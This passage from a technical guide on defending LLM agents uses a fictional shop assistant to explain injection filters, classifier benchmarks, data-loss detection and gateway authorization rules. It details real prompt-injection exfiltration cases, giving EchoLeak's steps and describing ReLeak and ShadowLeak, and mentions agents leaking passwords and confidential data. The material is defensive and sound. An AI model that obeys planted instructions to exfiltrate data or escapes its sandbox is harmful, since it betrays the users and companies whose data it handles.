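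Langflow, a tool for assembling agents, had a simpler fault. Its component for reading spreadsheet-like files always allowed dangerous code, because the developers had hardcoded that setting to "on". OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, because a prompt injection could run commands on the server. Such flaws are still common. ATHelper, in *Four CVEs in a week, all the same shape*, counted four entries published between May 4 and 6, 2026, in which software executed a model's output without checking it.

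### The cure from ordinary software

Microsoft's researchers say the model in the hotel finder worked as designed when it turned a request into a tool call. They advise developers to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Web developers have long treated visitors' input this way, and two of their standard protections also work here.

To use parameterised queries, the shop would replace model-written SQL for routine lookups with a tool that takes an order number. A programmer writes the tool's query once, and the model supplies only the value. The same principle would have protected the hotel search, because checking whether a hotel's city equals "Paris" doesn't require generating code. It also applies to Jinja, a Python template engine that fills in blanks in a prepared page or email and can evaluate expressions written in the template. The shop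 can safely pass the assistant's words to a fixed template as a value, but it shouldn't build the template out of them.

Output encoding protects the browser by replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for the same characters. The browser then displays a script tag as text instead of running it. Encoding alone would spoil the links and lists in the shop's replies, so its software can convert the few Markdown elements the shop needs into HTML and encode everything else.

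Both protections work only when a program can set the structure first and treat the outside text as a value. That isn't possible for the shop's Python scripts, because the model writes the whole program. It also isn't possible for the free-form queries that a product like Vanna produces, or for any text sent to the model. A filter is most useful in these cases, alongside a sandbox for any code that runs.

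### The case for filtering

A filter sits outside the model, so it works with any model. The shop rents its model and can't retrain it, but it can add a filter today and keep it when it changes supplier. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a classifier that screens tool outputs as the easiest defence to deploy, since neither the agent nor the model has to change. A company with many agents can also put the filter at the gateway. According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, administrators can then write the rules once and enforce them across the agents' tool calls.

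Filtering rules also have the advantage of being quick to deploy. If the security team learns of a new attack in the morning, a developer can write a rule of a few lines, test it and have it running by the afternoon. In Red Hat's product, the filtering service restarts automatically when its configuration changes. For a flaw like Vanna's, where no patch exists, a filtering rule may be one of the few measures available to a company that can't give up the feature.

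Pattern rules are also easy to audit because a reviewer can read a rule and see exactly which text it blocks. Trained classifiers are harder to audit because their decisions are almost as hard to inspect as the model's own.

Advocates of filtering generally don't claim that one filter is enough. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers for its Gemini assistant as one of several layers, added to a model already trained to resist attacks. The goal is to make attacks harder and push attackers towards methods that are easier to notice. This is reasonable, but layers help only to the extent that they fail on different attacks, so a second filter that looks for the same phrases as the first adds little.

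### Pattern rules in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for putting filters around a model. Its injection detection uses YARA, a rule language that security teams use to recognise malicious files. According to YARA's manual, a rule generally has a section of strings to search for and a condition that determines when the rule fires. NVIDIA's reference page *Agentic Security* lists four sets of default rules and recommends choosing among them based on where the output goes.

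| Name in the settings | What the rules detect | When to use them |
|---|---|---|
| code | Python code injection | An interpreter or another function receives the output |
| sqli | SQL injection | The output becomes part of a database query |
| template | Jinja template injection | Jinja renders the output |
| xss | Cross-site scripting | A browser displays the output as HTML or Markdown |

A developer turns rules on by naming them in the `injections` field. The `action` field sets what happens when a rule detects a match. With `reject`, the user gets an apology that names the type of attack. With `omit`, the toolkit removes the matching text and passes on the rest. NVIDIA recommends `reject` for production, which is sensible for code because removing part of a command can change what the rest does. For example, an SQL command that deletes one customer's order would delete every order if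 it lost its final condition.

Two more fields are for a company's own rules. `yara_path` points to a folder of rule files, and `yara_rules` holds rules written directly into the configuration. Suppose the shop wants a second safeguard behind its read-only database account, a rule that rejects any output containing a command to change its main tables:

```yaml
rails:
  config:
    injection_detection:
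      injections:
        - shop_write_sql
      action: reject
      yara_rules:
        shop_write_sql: |-
          rule shop_write_sql {
            strings:
              $write = /\b(delete\s+from|drop\s+table|update)\s+(orders|customers|refunds)\b/ nocase
            condition:
              $write
          }
  output:
    flows:
      - injection detection
```

The long line is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The vertical bars separate alternatives, `\s+` stands for one or more spaces or line breaks, and `\b` marks the edge of a word. The rule looks for "delete from", "drop table" or "update", followed by the name of one of three tables. `nocase` makes it ignore the difference between capital and lowercase letters, and the condition makes the rule trigger on even one match.

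The surrounding settings are easy to get wrong. NVIDIA tells developers to also list an inline rule's name under `injections`. Inline rules override the rules in the folder, so this configuration runs the shop's rule without any of the defaults. To run both, the team would put its rule in a folder with copies of the default files and point `yara_path` there.

A customer asks whether the shop will tell her if her parcel is late. The assistant writes, "Yes, we update customers by email whenever there is a delay." The words "update customers" match the rule, so she gets an apology about an attempted exploit.

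The developer could tighten the rule by requiring the word "set" after the table's name, as SQL does in an update. The customer would then get her answer, but the rule would still reject "You can update orders set for delivery tomorrow." SQL's keywords are English words, so some overlap is unavoidable. There is also more than one way to write the same SQL command, and a tighter rule catches fewer of these variants.

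A better fix is to apply the rule only to text being sent to the database, where "update customers" is a command. Replies to customers would go through the cross-site scripting rules. Red Hat's version of the toolkit has a separate service that checks any text a developer sends it, including the contents of a tool call. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) explains that one server can hold several configurations and that each request can specify which one to use. The shop could therefore check queries and replies against different rules without running two systems.

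### A filter that never ran

The last three lines of the shop's configuration are the output flow, which makes the toolkit run injection detection on what the model writes. NVIDIA says on its reference page that developers must specify the rules and the action and include this flow, but the complete example further down the page leaves it out.

The example then asks the model for a Python script that fetches the weather in Santa Clara. The printed answer is a full script that makes a network request, with no warning. A separate NVIDIA tutorial, *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails*, uses the same four sets of rules and includes the flow, and there the toolkit refuses an almost identical request.

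The two examples used different models, so they are not a controlled comparison, and the rules might have matched one script but not the other. But according to NVIDIA's instructions, the configuration without the flow is incomplete. A developer who copied it would have injection rules that never run, and an auditor who read only the list of rules would probably approve it.

The shop can catch this mistake by testing the filter with text it must block. The team adds a harmless trigger phrase to the build pipeline and stops the release if the filter lets the phrase through. Red Hat's checking service also helps, because its response lists each check that ran and its result. If injection detection is missing from that list for a harmless message, it didn't run.

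The weather script also shows that the working filter can block answers to harmless requests. The default Python rules blocked this one because they cover code that uses shells or the network. This might be acceptable for the shop, since a script that compares charges with a spreadsheet doesn't need the network. A company whose assistant helps programmers would find the same rules close to unusable.

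### Static analysis of generated code

Matching strings is a poor way to check text that has a grammar, such as a web address. When GitHub reviewed Copilot, it found an example in the agent's tool for fetching web pages. The tool used a regular expression to check addresses against a list of trusted sites without splitting them into their parts, so an attacker's address could pass as a trusted one. A planted instruction could then make the agent send the developer's access token to the attacker. GitHub stopped the tool from relying on that list and now requires confirmation for any address the tool hasn't fetched before.

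Static analysis examines the structure of code without running it. Meta's *CodeShield* does this for code written by models, combining regular expressions with Semgrep rules that match the code's parsed structure. Such a rule can, for example, distinguish a call to the command line from a comment that mentions one. CodeShield handles eight programming languages and covers more than 50 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of coding mistakes.

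CodeShield scans code in two stages to keep waits short. The first is a quick scan that takes less than 100 milliseconds. Only code that looks suspicious goes on to a fuller analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own systems, the quick scan was enough in about 90% of cases. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, on a labelled set of insecure code, 96% of CodeShield's alarms were correct (precision) and it caught 79% of the insecure code (recall).

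These figures measure how well CodeShield finds insecure code, such as a program that stores passwords with a weak method, not how well it finds malicious code, which may contain no coding mistakes. For example, a planted instruction could get the shop's assistant to write a script in correct, ordinary Python that reads the customer's bank transactions and sends them to an outside address. Meta lists malicious code from prompt injection among the risks that CodeShield addresses, but only "in conjunction with other scanners". The tool therefore suits a coding assistant, whose mistakes end up in a finished product, better than it suits the shop's short-lived scripts.

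The other scanners belong to LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source collection of filters for agents. One, Prompt Guard 2, is a classifier. Another, AlignmentCheck, uses a model to read the agent's reasoning and look for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's task. Vaughan reports that LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%, and that AlignmentCheck alone reduced it to 2.9% but required more computation. The attacks in AgentDojo mostly try to trigger actions such as bank transfers, so CodeShield probably contributed little to LlamaFirewall's result.

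Static analysis gives much stronger protection when the code has a narrow purpose. Semantic Kernel's repaired check can reject everything outside a short list of constructs because a search filter needs little more than comparisons, and a calculator needs even less. But the shop's scripts have to open files, loop over rows and use libraries, and a list long enough to permit all that would also permit a lot of harmful code.

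### Classifiers for planted instructions

Injected instructions have no fixed syntax to check, and an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways. Filters for incoming text therefore tend to use classifiers, small models trained on examples of injected and harmless text. The classifier scores each new text, and the filter acts when the score crosses a threshold.

*RAISED* (2026) describes an agent in which Prompt Guard 2 scores each tool response before the agent reads it. The classifier has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the model it protects. If the safety score is below 0.5, the software replaces the entire response with a notice that the data was omitted.

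If the shop's assistant retrieves forty orders and one delivery note contains a planted instruction, replacing everything means the assistant loses all forty. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use such a note to stop the assistant from helping. When only some of the emails or files contain malicious instructions, Google's filter for Gemini removes those and lets the assistant answer from the rest.

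Liu tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text that agents read. To get harmless examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and saved the results, without using a model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean one. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu put its attacks in product names, which a seller on a marketplace would write, so this test is close to the shop's situation. A third benchmark, BIPIA, has attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers about code.

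The table shows five of the classifiers. The second column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks in which the classifier flagged at least one harmless result at its normal threshold. For the other columns, Liu set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark, and counted how many injected texts it caught.

| Classifier | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
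|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The best of these filters work well for their purpose. Horizon-Labs's classifier caught every attack in the simulated shop and most of those in AgentDojo, with hardly any false alarms. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker would do better against all five filters.

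A team choosing a classifier by BIPIA scores would have picked PIGuard, which missed almost every attack in AgentDojo and gave its maximum danger score to a harmless password-change confirmation. Liu attributes PIGuard's success on BIPIA to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts.

Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect the same attack inside a tool result. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with other attacks. Horizon-Labs's training data did include instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts that could be checked.

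All the classifiers miss some kinds of attack. Some of the instructions planted in BIPIA are for an unrelated but harmless task, and no classifier except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these. Liu also tried general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as judges and told them what the user had asked for. They caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the two agent benchmarks, which is less than the best small classifiers caught, and they needed far more computing. Liu asked the judges about unwanted actions, so they might have caught different attacks if asked a different question.

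Simple changes to a classifier's input can prevent some false alarms. Tool results often contain field names and punctuation that are unusual for a classifier trained on prose. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's results, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before at its normal threshold. Another classifier, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling τ-bench's results as tool output instead of "other" reduced its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

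A classifier's false alarm rate is also much more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than its detection rate, which makes false alarms easier to test when choosing a classifier. The shop can replay a week of ordinary tool calls through each candidate and count how many customers would not have received an answer.

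## Filtering text for leaking data

The shop can add a second filter that checks outgoing text for card numbers, customer records and suspicious web addresses, in case a planted instruction gets past its classifier. The check doesn't depend on why this material is there, so it can also stop leaks that involve no attacker. Companies have long checked email and file transfers this way, a practice called data loss prevention (DLP). Language models make leaks harder to catch because they can reword, translate or split up the data before it leaves.

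### Where data gets out

| Channel | Example at the shop | Where a filter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | A reply contains another customer's address | The reply, before the customer sees it |
| Over-broad retrieval | A search for the returns policy also finds a file on fraud cases | The retrieved text, before the model reads it |
| Outgoing tool call | The assistant emails order data to a stranger | The recipient and contents of the call |
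| Image or link | A web address carries order data | The address, before the browser loads it |
| System prompt | The assistant recites its internal refund limits | The reply |
| Outside services | An employee pastes a complaint into a public chatbot | The employee's browser |

A filter can catch leaks only in the traffic it inspects. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and read a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit the attacker's website with that data in the address. The request came from the agent's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' laptops and browsers could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

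Agents can also leak data during ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share) and leaked live passwords. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that when the data security company Cyberhaven tested five models, the agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks. Cyberhaven designed the tasks itself and sells protection against such leaks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies.

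Once an employee pastes data into an outside service, the data's safety depends on that service's settings. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reported that a storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the files also included business documents. No one has confirmed that a criminal found the bucket, but reading it would not have required a prompt injection. The only filter that could have helped a 302.ai customer is one that stopped the employee from pasting the data.

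### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is one of the best-documented leaks through an automatically loaded image. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM scope violation". Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the path of the data:

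1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a project. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model reads them all as one text.
3. The model follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's address contains the most sensitive details from the documents.
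4. The chat window loads the image automatically, and the request delivers the details to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had controls against most of this. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but the email read like a request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through. An output filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual Markdown notation and missed links written another way. The browser enforced a content security policy, a list of sites from which the page could load images. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch other addresses on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

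Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers knew of any victims.

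Only researchers are known to have carried out EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. In one of those earlier attacks, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), an email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user then had to click the link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

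The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, has since found three more such leaks in Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported them in December. All three began with an unread email, and Microsoft's protection against planted instructions stopped none of them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the data got out. One attack put the data into an image address that Microsoft's Bing service then fetched. Another had Copilot save a document with a link containing the data, and a background process at Microsoft followed the link. The third ran Python in Copilot's code sandbox, which was supposed to have no network access, and sent the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September and November 2026, and Cato knows of no customers who were affected.

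A filter on Copilot's answers could have caught only the image. Copilot had gained the ability to write files and to run code, and each ability needed its own check.

### How a rule recognises confidential data

The simplest detectors look for a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row. Many other numbers have 16 digits too, so a good card rule also applies the Luhn check, a test built into every card number. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. If the total is a multiple of 10, the number could be a real card. Here is the check on a number that payment companies publish for testing:

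```
Card number    4  0  1  2    8  8  8  8    8  8  8  8    1  8  8  1
Doubled        8  0  2  2   16  8 16  8   16  8 16  8    2  8 16  1
Minus 9        8  0  2  2    7  8  7  8    7  8  7  8    2  8  7  1
```

The last row adds up to 90, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail. One in ten random numbers also passes, so if the shop's parcel codes had 16 digits, the rule would flag about a tenth of them as card numbers. Rules therefore often also require a nearby word such as "card" or "expiry".

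Passwords and access keys have no checksum that works for all of them, but machine-made ones look random. An entropy test measures this from the share *p* of each character in the string:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The 40-character phrase "please refund the customer for the order" has an entropy of 3.7 bits per character. A random 40-character key made of letters, digits and a couple of symbols typically has about 4.8. Secret scanners often set the threshold at 4.5, which would catch a cloud provider's access key. A string of *n* characters can't exceed log₂ *n* bits per character, so this threshold misses anything shorter than 23 characters, including a random 16-character password. It also flags harmless strings that look random, such as long tracking codes.

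Names and addresses don't look random and follow no fixed format. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label the people, places and organisations in a text. It can find "Ben Okafor" in almost any sentence, but the label doesn't show whether Ben is a customer, an author or the person asking. At a support desk, where most replies contain a name, detecting one is a weak reason to block a reply.

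The filter can use exact matching to identify whose data a reply contains. The shop's software removes the spaces from each customer's phone number, computes a hash (a code that is always the same for the same input) and stores it in a list. The filter does the same with every phone number in a reply and looks for the result in the list, so it doesn't need a readable copy of the customer database. With ordinary hashes, a thief who got the list could recover the phone numbers, because there are few enough possible numbers to hash them all and compare. The software should therefore mix a secret key into the hashes. It also has to update the list as customers join, or the filter will miss the newest customers' numbers.

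For longer texts, such as a contract or the system prompt, companies use document fingerprints. The software hashes every run of, say, five words and measures how many runs in a reply also occur in the protected document. A 100-word passage has 96 such runs. Copying half of the passage would still produce many matches, but changing every fifth word would leave none.

### What happens when the model rewrites the data

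Developers designed data loss prevention (DLP) tools mostly to stop leaks by careless employees, who copy files unchanged. An attacker who controls a model can tell it to disguise the data.

| Detector | Paraphrase | Translation | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern with checksum | Misses digits written as words | Usually still works, since digits stay the same | Misses a number spread over two messages |
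| Entropy test | Misses a key that the model spells out | Usually still works | Misses pieces that are too short |
| Named-entity recognition | Misses "the man at number 14 with the twins" | Works only in languages it knows | Finds the pieces but may not connect them |
| Exact matching | Misses a value in another form, such as a nickname | Misses names in another alphabet | Misses partial values |
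| Document fingerprint | Misses most of it | Misses all of it | Misses short extracts |
| Sensitivity label | Unaffected if it keeps the text from the model, useless afterwards | Same | Same |
| Marker string | Misses the leak if the marker drops out | Works if the model copies the marker | Misses a broken marker |

Encoding can also hide leaked data from a filter. The filter can decode common encodings before checking the text, but it can't try every encoding a model can produce. It should decode web addresses, where browsers encode some characters anyway.

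The filter works much better if it checks data before the model gets it. A row from the shop's database still has Ben's phone number in its original form, so exact matching can catch it before the model can rewrite it. This check can't cover data the assistant needs for its work, such as the phone number of the customer it is helping, but it does work for the over-broad search, where the assistant didn't need the fraud file.

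### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", is a tag that a person or program attaches to an email or file. A rule then acts on the tag without examining the text. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a rule that excludes every email and Office or PDF document labelled Confidential from Copilot. The article's author tested the rule by sending a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

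The author ran that test after Microsoft fixed the rule. Customers had reported on January 21, 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails, and on February 3 Microsoft blamed an error in its code. The rule ignored the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent emails often include the messages they reply to, so incoming mail was probably exposed too. The customers had set everything up correctly, and no attacker was involved.

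The harm was probably limited, since the affected folders belong to the user and the summaries would mostly have gone to people who could already open the emails. But a company that had promised a client to keep a case away from AI tools would have unknowingly broken that promise. According to Office365ITPros, checking the Sent Items folder looks like an easy test. A company could run this test itself by labelling a harmless message in every folder and regularly asking the assistant about each one.

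Labels can also cover less than their names suggest. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps "remains available" to it elsewhere, for example in Teams. Labels don't protect content that nobody has labelled, and when a model summarizes a confidential file, the summary is new text without a label. Information-flow control tries to close this gap by making the label follow the data.

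### Marker strings

The shop's testers could tell that a record had leaked by the random marker in Ben's delivery note. The shop can use the same trick in a live system by adding a few invented customers to its real database, each with a unique string in the address field, and blocking any outgoing text that contains one of those strings. There is no legitimate reason to return these records, so false alarms should be very rare. The rule would probably catch a theft of the whole customer table but not the theft of one real customer's record.

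A marker can also reveal a leak outside the company if it is something a thief will want to use. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos tested this by sending nearly two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained its own web links and working credentials, including keys to empty cloud accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that any use of these showed that somebody had read the prompt. Dragos found attackers inside three companies that host AI models, none of which had known. In the largest breach, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods and tried some of the keys within hours.

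Some leaks involved no break-in. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used the planted data, often even though Dragos had asked for "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider should store nothing. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) lists these ignored settings alongside the breaches. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many hosting companies, dropped the three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. The shop has the same problem because it rents its model and can't inspect its supplier's servers, but it can send planted data through them to check for leaks.

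Bait credentials can expose a theft quickly. The blogger hrbrmstr runs decoy servers that offer fake configuration files with planted keys, which trigger an alert when someone tries to use them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who took 53 of these keys in six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. But the alert comes after the data has left, and a thief who reads the customer records and ignores the keys triggers no alert.

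### Rules in plain language that a model applies

No pattern can recognise that "the man at number 14 with the twins" identifies someone, but another model might. The shop could train a classifier for this, but it would need many labelled examples and retraining whenever the rule changed. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, the developer sends the rule with every request, along with the text to check, and so can change the rule by editing it, without retraining the model. The model reasons about how the rule applies and returns a verdict, and the developer can read the reasoning.

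For the shop, the rule might look like this:

```text
Decide whether a reply from the shop's assistant breaks this rule.

RULE
A reply must not tell a customer anything about another customer's
orders, address, contact details or purchases.

BREAKS THE RULE
- a description from which the reader could work out who is meant
- a hint about what a particular person bought, in any language

ALLOWED
- details of a gift recipient that this customer entered
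- contact details of the courier or the shop
- totals that describe no single person, such as monthly sales

ANSWER
BREAKS or ALLOWED, and the line that decided it.
```

The exceptions are about as long as the prohibition because without them the model would have to guess whether a gift recipient counts as another customer. The red team can also use a rule this specific as a custom policy in Promptfoo.

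Models like this can recognize paraphrased or translated data that every detector in the previous table would miss, but they are worse at checking facts. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard cannot determine whether a phone number in a reply belongs to Ben or to the person asking, while exact matching can do so immediately. Like the scanners' model judges, it can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in the text it checks, and its verdict on a borderline reply may vary.

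OpenAI built the models mainly to moderate content, such as fake product reviews, so the shop would have to measure how well they find leaks. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that the models are too slow and expensive to check everything. In its own systems, it uses small classifiers to choose which content to check more thoroughly. Anyone can download the models' weights, which come in sizes of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the shop could run the checker on its own machines and avoid sending customer data to another company.

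### Links, images and allowed destinations

A web address can carry data in any encoding, so searching addresses for leaked data is a poor defence. It is easier to control which addresses can appear. Gemini never displays images from outside sites, and Google says EchoLeak's method therefore doesn't apply to it. Links are harder to give up because people want to click on them. Gemini checks them against Google's Safe Browsing service and replaces suspicious ones with a notice. This works against sites that Google already distrusts, but may miss an address that an attacker has just registered. Amazon stopped rendering links altogether in Amazon Q, its business assistant.

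The Copilot flaws show two ways a sanitiser can fail. EchoLeak's link got through because the filter recognised only one notation. It is safer to convert the whole reply to HTML before inspecting its links and images, since every notation the converter accepts ends up as the same few HTML elements. In SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026, the browser loaded an image before the sanitiser had removed it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Assistants often display a reply while the model is still generating it, so the sanitiser has to hold back each link or image until it has checked the complete address.

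SearchLeak also required the user to click a link to a trusted Microsoft site, which led to disagreement about its severity. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft rated it 6.5 because of the click, the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Varonis called it critical.

An allowlist of destinations is stricter than a search for suspicious addresses because it rejects everything that nobody has approved. But data can still leak through an approved site if that site fetches outside addresses for anyone who asks. EchoLeak leaked data this way through an allowlisted Teams service, SearchLeak used Bing's image search, and one of the three ReLeak attacks also used Bing. Before adding a site to the list, a team should therefore check whether the site can fetch or redirect to other addresses, and should approve single pages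 instead of the whole site where possible.

The shop can avoid most of this because its assistant needs only a handful of links. The model writes a short code such as `REFUND_PAGE`, and the shop's software replaces it with the real address and the logged-in customer's order number. As with a parameterised query, the model picks from fixed options and never writes the address itself. The sanitiser then removes every other link and image. Customers lose links to couriers' tracking pages until a developer adds a code for them, but this is a minor drawback. The shop has to treat any file that the assistant creates the same way, because a link in a document could also leak data.

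### A complete policy for the support assistant

The shop can now write down its rule about other customers' data so that software can enforce it:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Scope | Replies, emails and files that the assistant produces in a customer's session |
| Detectors | Exact matching of email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and order numbers; card pattern with Luhn check; marker strings; the plain-language rule |
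| Threshold for logging | The plain-language check answers BREAKS |
| Threshold for masking | One field from another customer's record, or any valid card number |
| Threshold for blocking | Two fields from the same other customer's record, or any marker string |
| Action | Log: send the reply and record the event. Mask: replace the value with asterisks, leaving the last four digits of a card. Block: hold the reply and pass the ticket to an employee |
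| Exception | Exact matches with values in the customer's own record, values she typed in this conversation, and the shop's own contact details |
| If a detector fails | Hold the reply until it works again or an employee takes over |
| Owner | Head of customer support, who reviews the rule every three months |

Suppose Anna asks about a missing parcel, and the assistant replies that it went to Ben, giving his address and mobile number. The filter blocks the reply because two fields match Ben's record. If the reply had contained only the mobile number, the filter would have replaced it with asterisks. If the assistant had written that the man at number 14 with the twins has her parcel, the exact detectors would have found nothing. The plain-language check might have flagged the reply, but it only logs, so Anna would still have received the reply and an employee would have learned of it later.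 The shop could let this check block replies too, once the log shows how often it is wrong.

The exception for Anna's own record keeps the filter from masking her address if she and Ben share a household. Without the exception for values she typed, she could enter a stranger's phone number, ask the assistant to repeat it, and learn from the asterisks that the stranger is a customer. She could still ask whether the number belongs to Ben, and exact matching would miss a reply of "yes" that confirmed it. Only the plain-language check could recognise that leak, and only if it sees her question along with the reply.

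The log entry should record the rule, the time and an internal record number, but not the matched value, or the filter would itself leak data into the log.

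## Limiting what the system may do: rules on tool calls and sandboxes

Every filter on the shop's text has to recognise the text it should block, and an attacker can often reword or disguise that text. The shop can also limit what the assistant can do, whatever it has read. It already did this when it restricted the database account to the logged-in customer's orders, which stopped the courier story from working.

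AWS advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor, since nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance. The model produces only text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into tool calls. The assistant can query a database or send an email only through these calls, so a check on them works the same whether an attacker hijacked the model or the model made a mistake. The main thing this check misses is the reply to the customer, which can leak data without a tool call, so the shop still needs its output filter.

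AWS considers two alternatives and finds neither sufficient. Programmers could hard-code every step, but the shop would then have an ordinary application with a chat window. A person could approve every action, but this would use up much of the time the agent saves, and people get tired of approving actions.

The check also has to run outside the model, because it can't depend on the judgment it is supposed to limit. AWS would keep it out of the tools' code as well. Checks in that code are harder to bypass than a system prompt, but a company with fifty tools might have to read fifty programs to find out who may issue a refund. A central set of rules makes it easier to apply least privilege, the security principle that each program gets only the permissions its task requires.

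### One tool call through a gateway

Anna logs in to the shop and asks where her parcel is. The login service has given her session a token, which is a short, digitally signed record of facts about her (claims). The gateway checks the signature to detect any change to the claims.

The model decides to look up her orders and writes a call with the tool's name and a customer number. The shop's software sends this call to the gateway along with the token. In AWS's service, AgentCore Policy, the gateway then builds an authorization request from the two, as AWS shows in its developer documentation. For Anna's question, the request would look like this:

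| Part | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Anna's account, with the claims `customer_id` = A118 and `email` = anna@example.com | The token |
| Action | `ShopDb___get_orders` | The tool's name in the call |
| Resource | The shop's gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | `customerId` = A118 | The arguments that the model wrote |

A policy engine checks the request against the rules, and the gateway forwards the call to the database tool only if the engine allows it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service logs every decision, so the security team can later see which calls the assistant attempted. The check adds little delay. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* states that developers report typical decision times below a millisecond.

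The gateway checks only the calls that reach it. If a developer fixes an urgent problem by giving the assistant a direct database connection, the gateway's rules don't apply to queries on that connection. The shop should therefore set up its tools to accept calls only from the gateway.

### Reading and writing Cedar rules

AgentCore Policy uses Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization rules. A Cedar rule begins with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`, then names the principal (who is asking), the action (which tool) and the resource (which gateway). It can end with `when` and `unless` clauses, and the rule applies only if each `when` clause is true and each `unless` clause is false.

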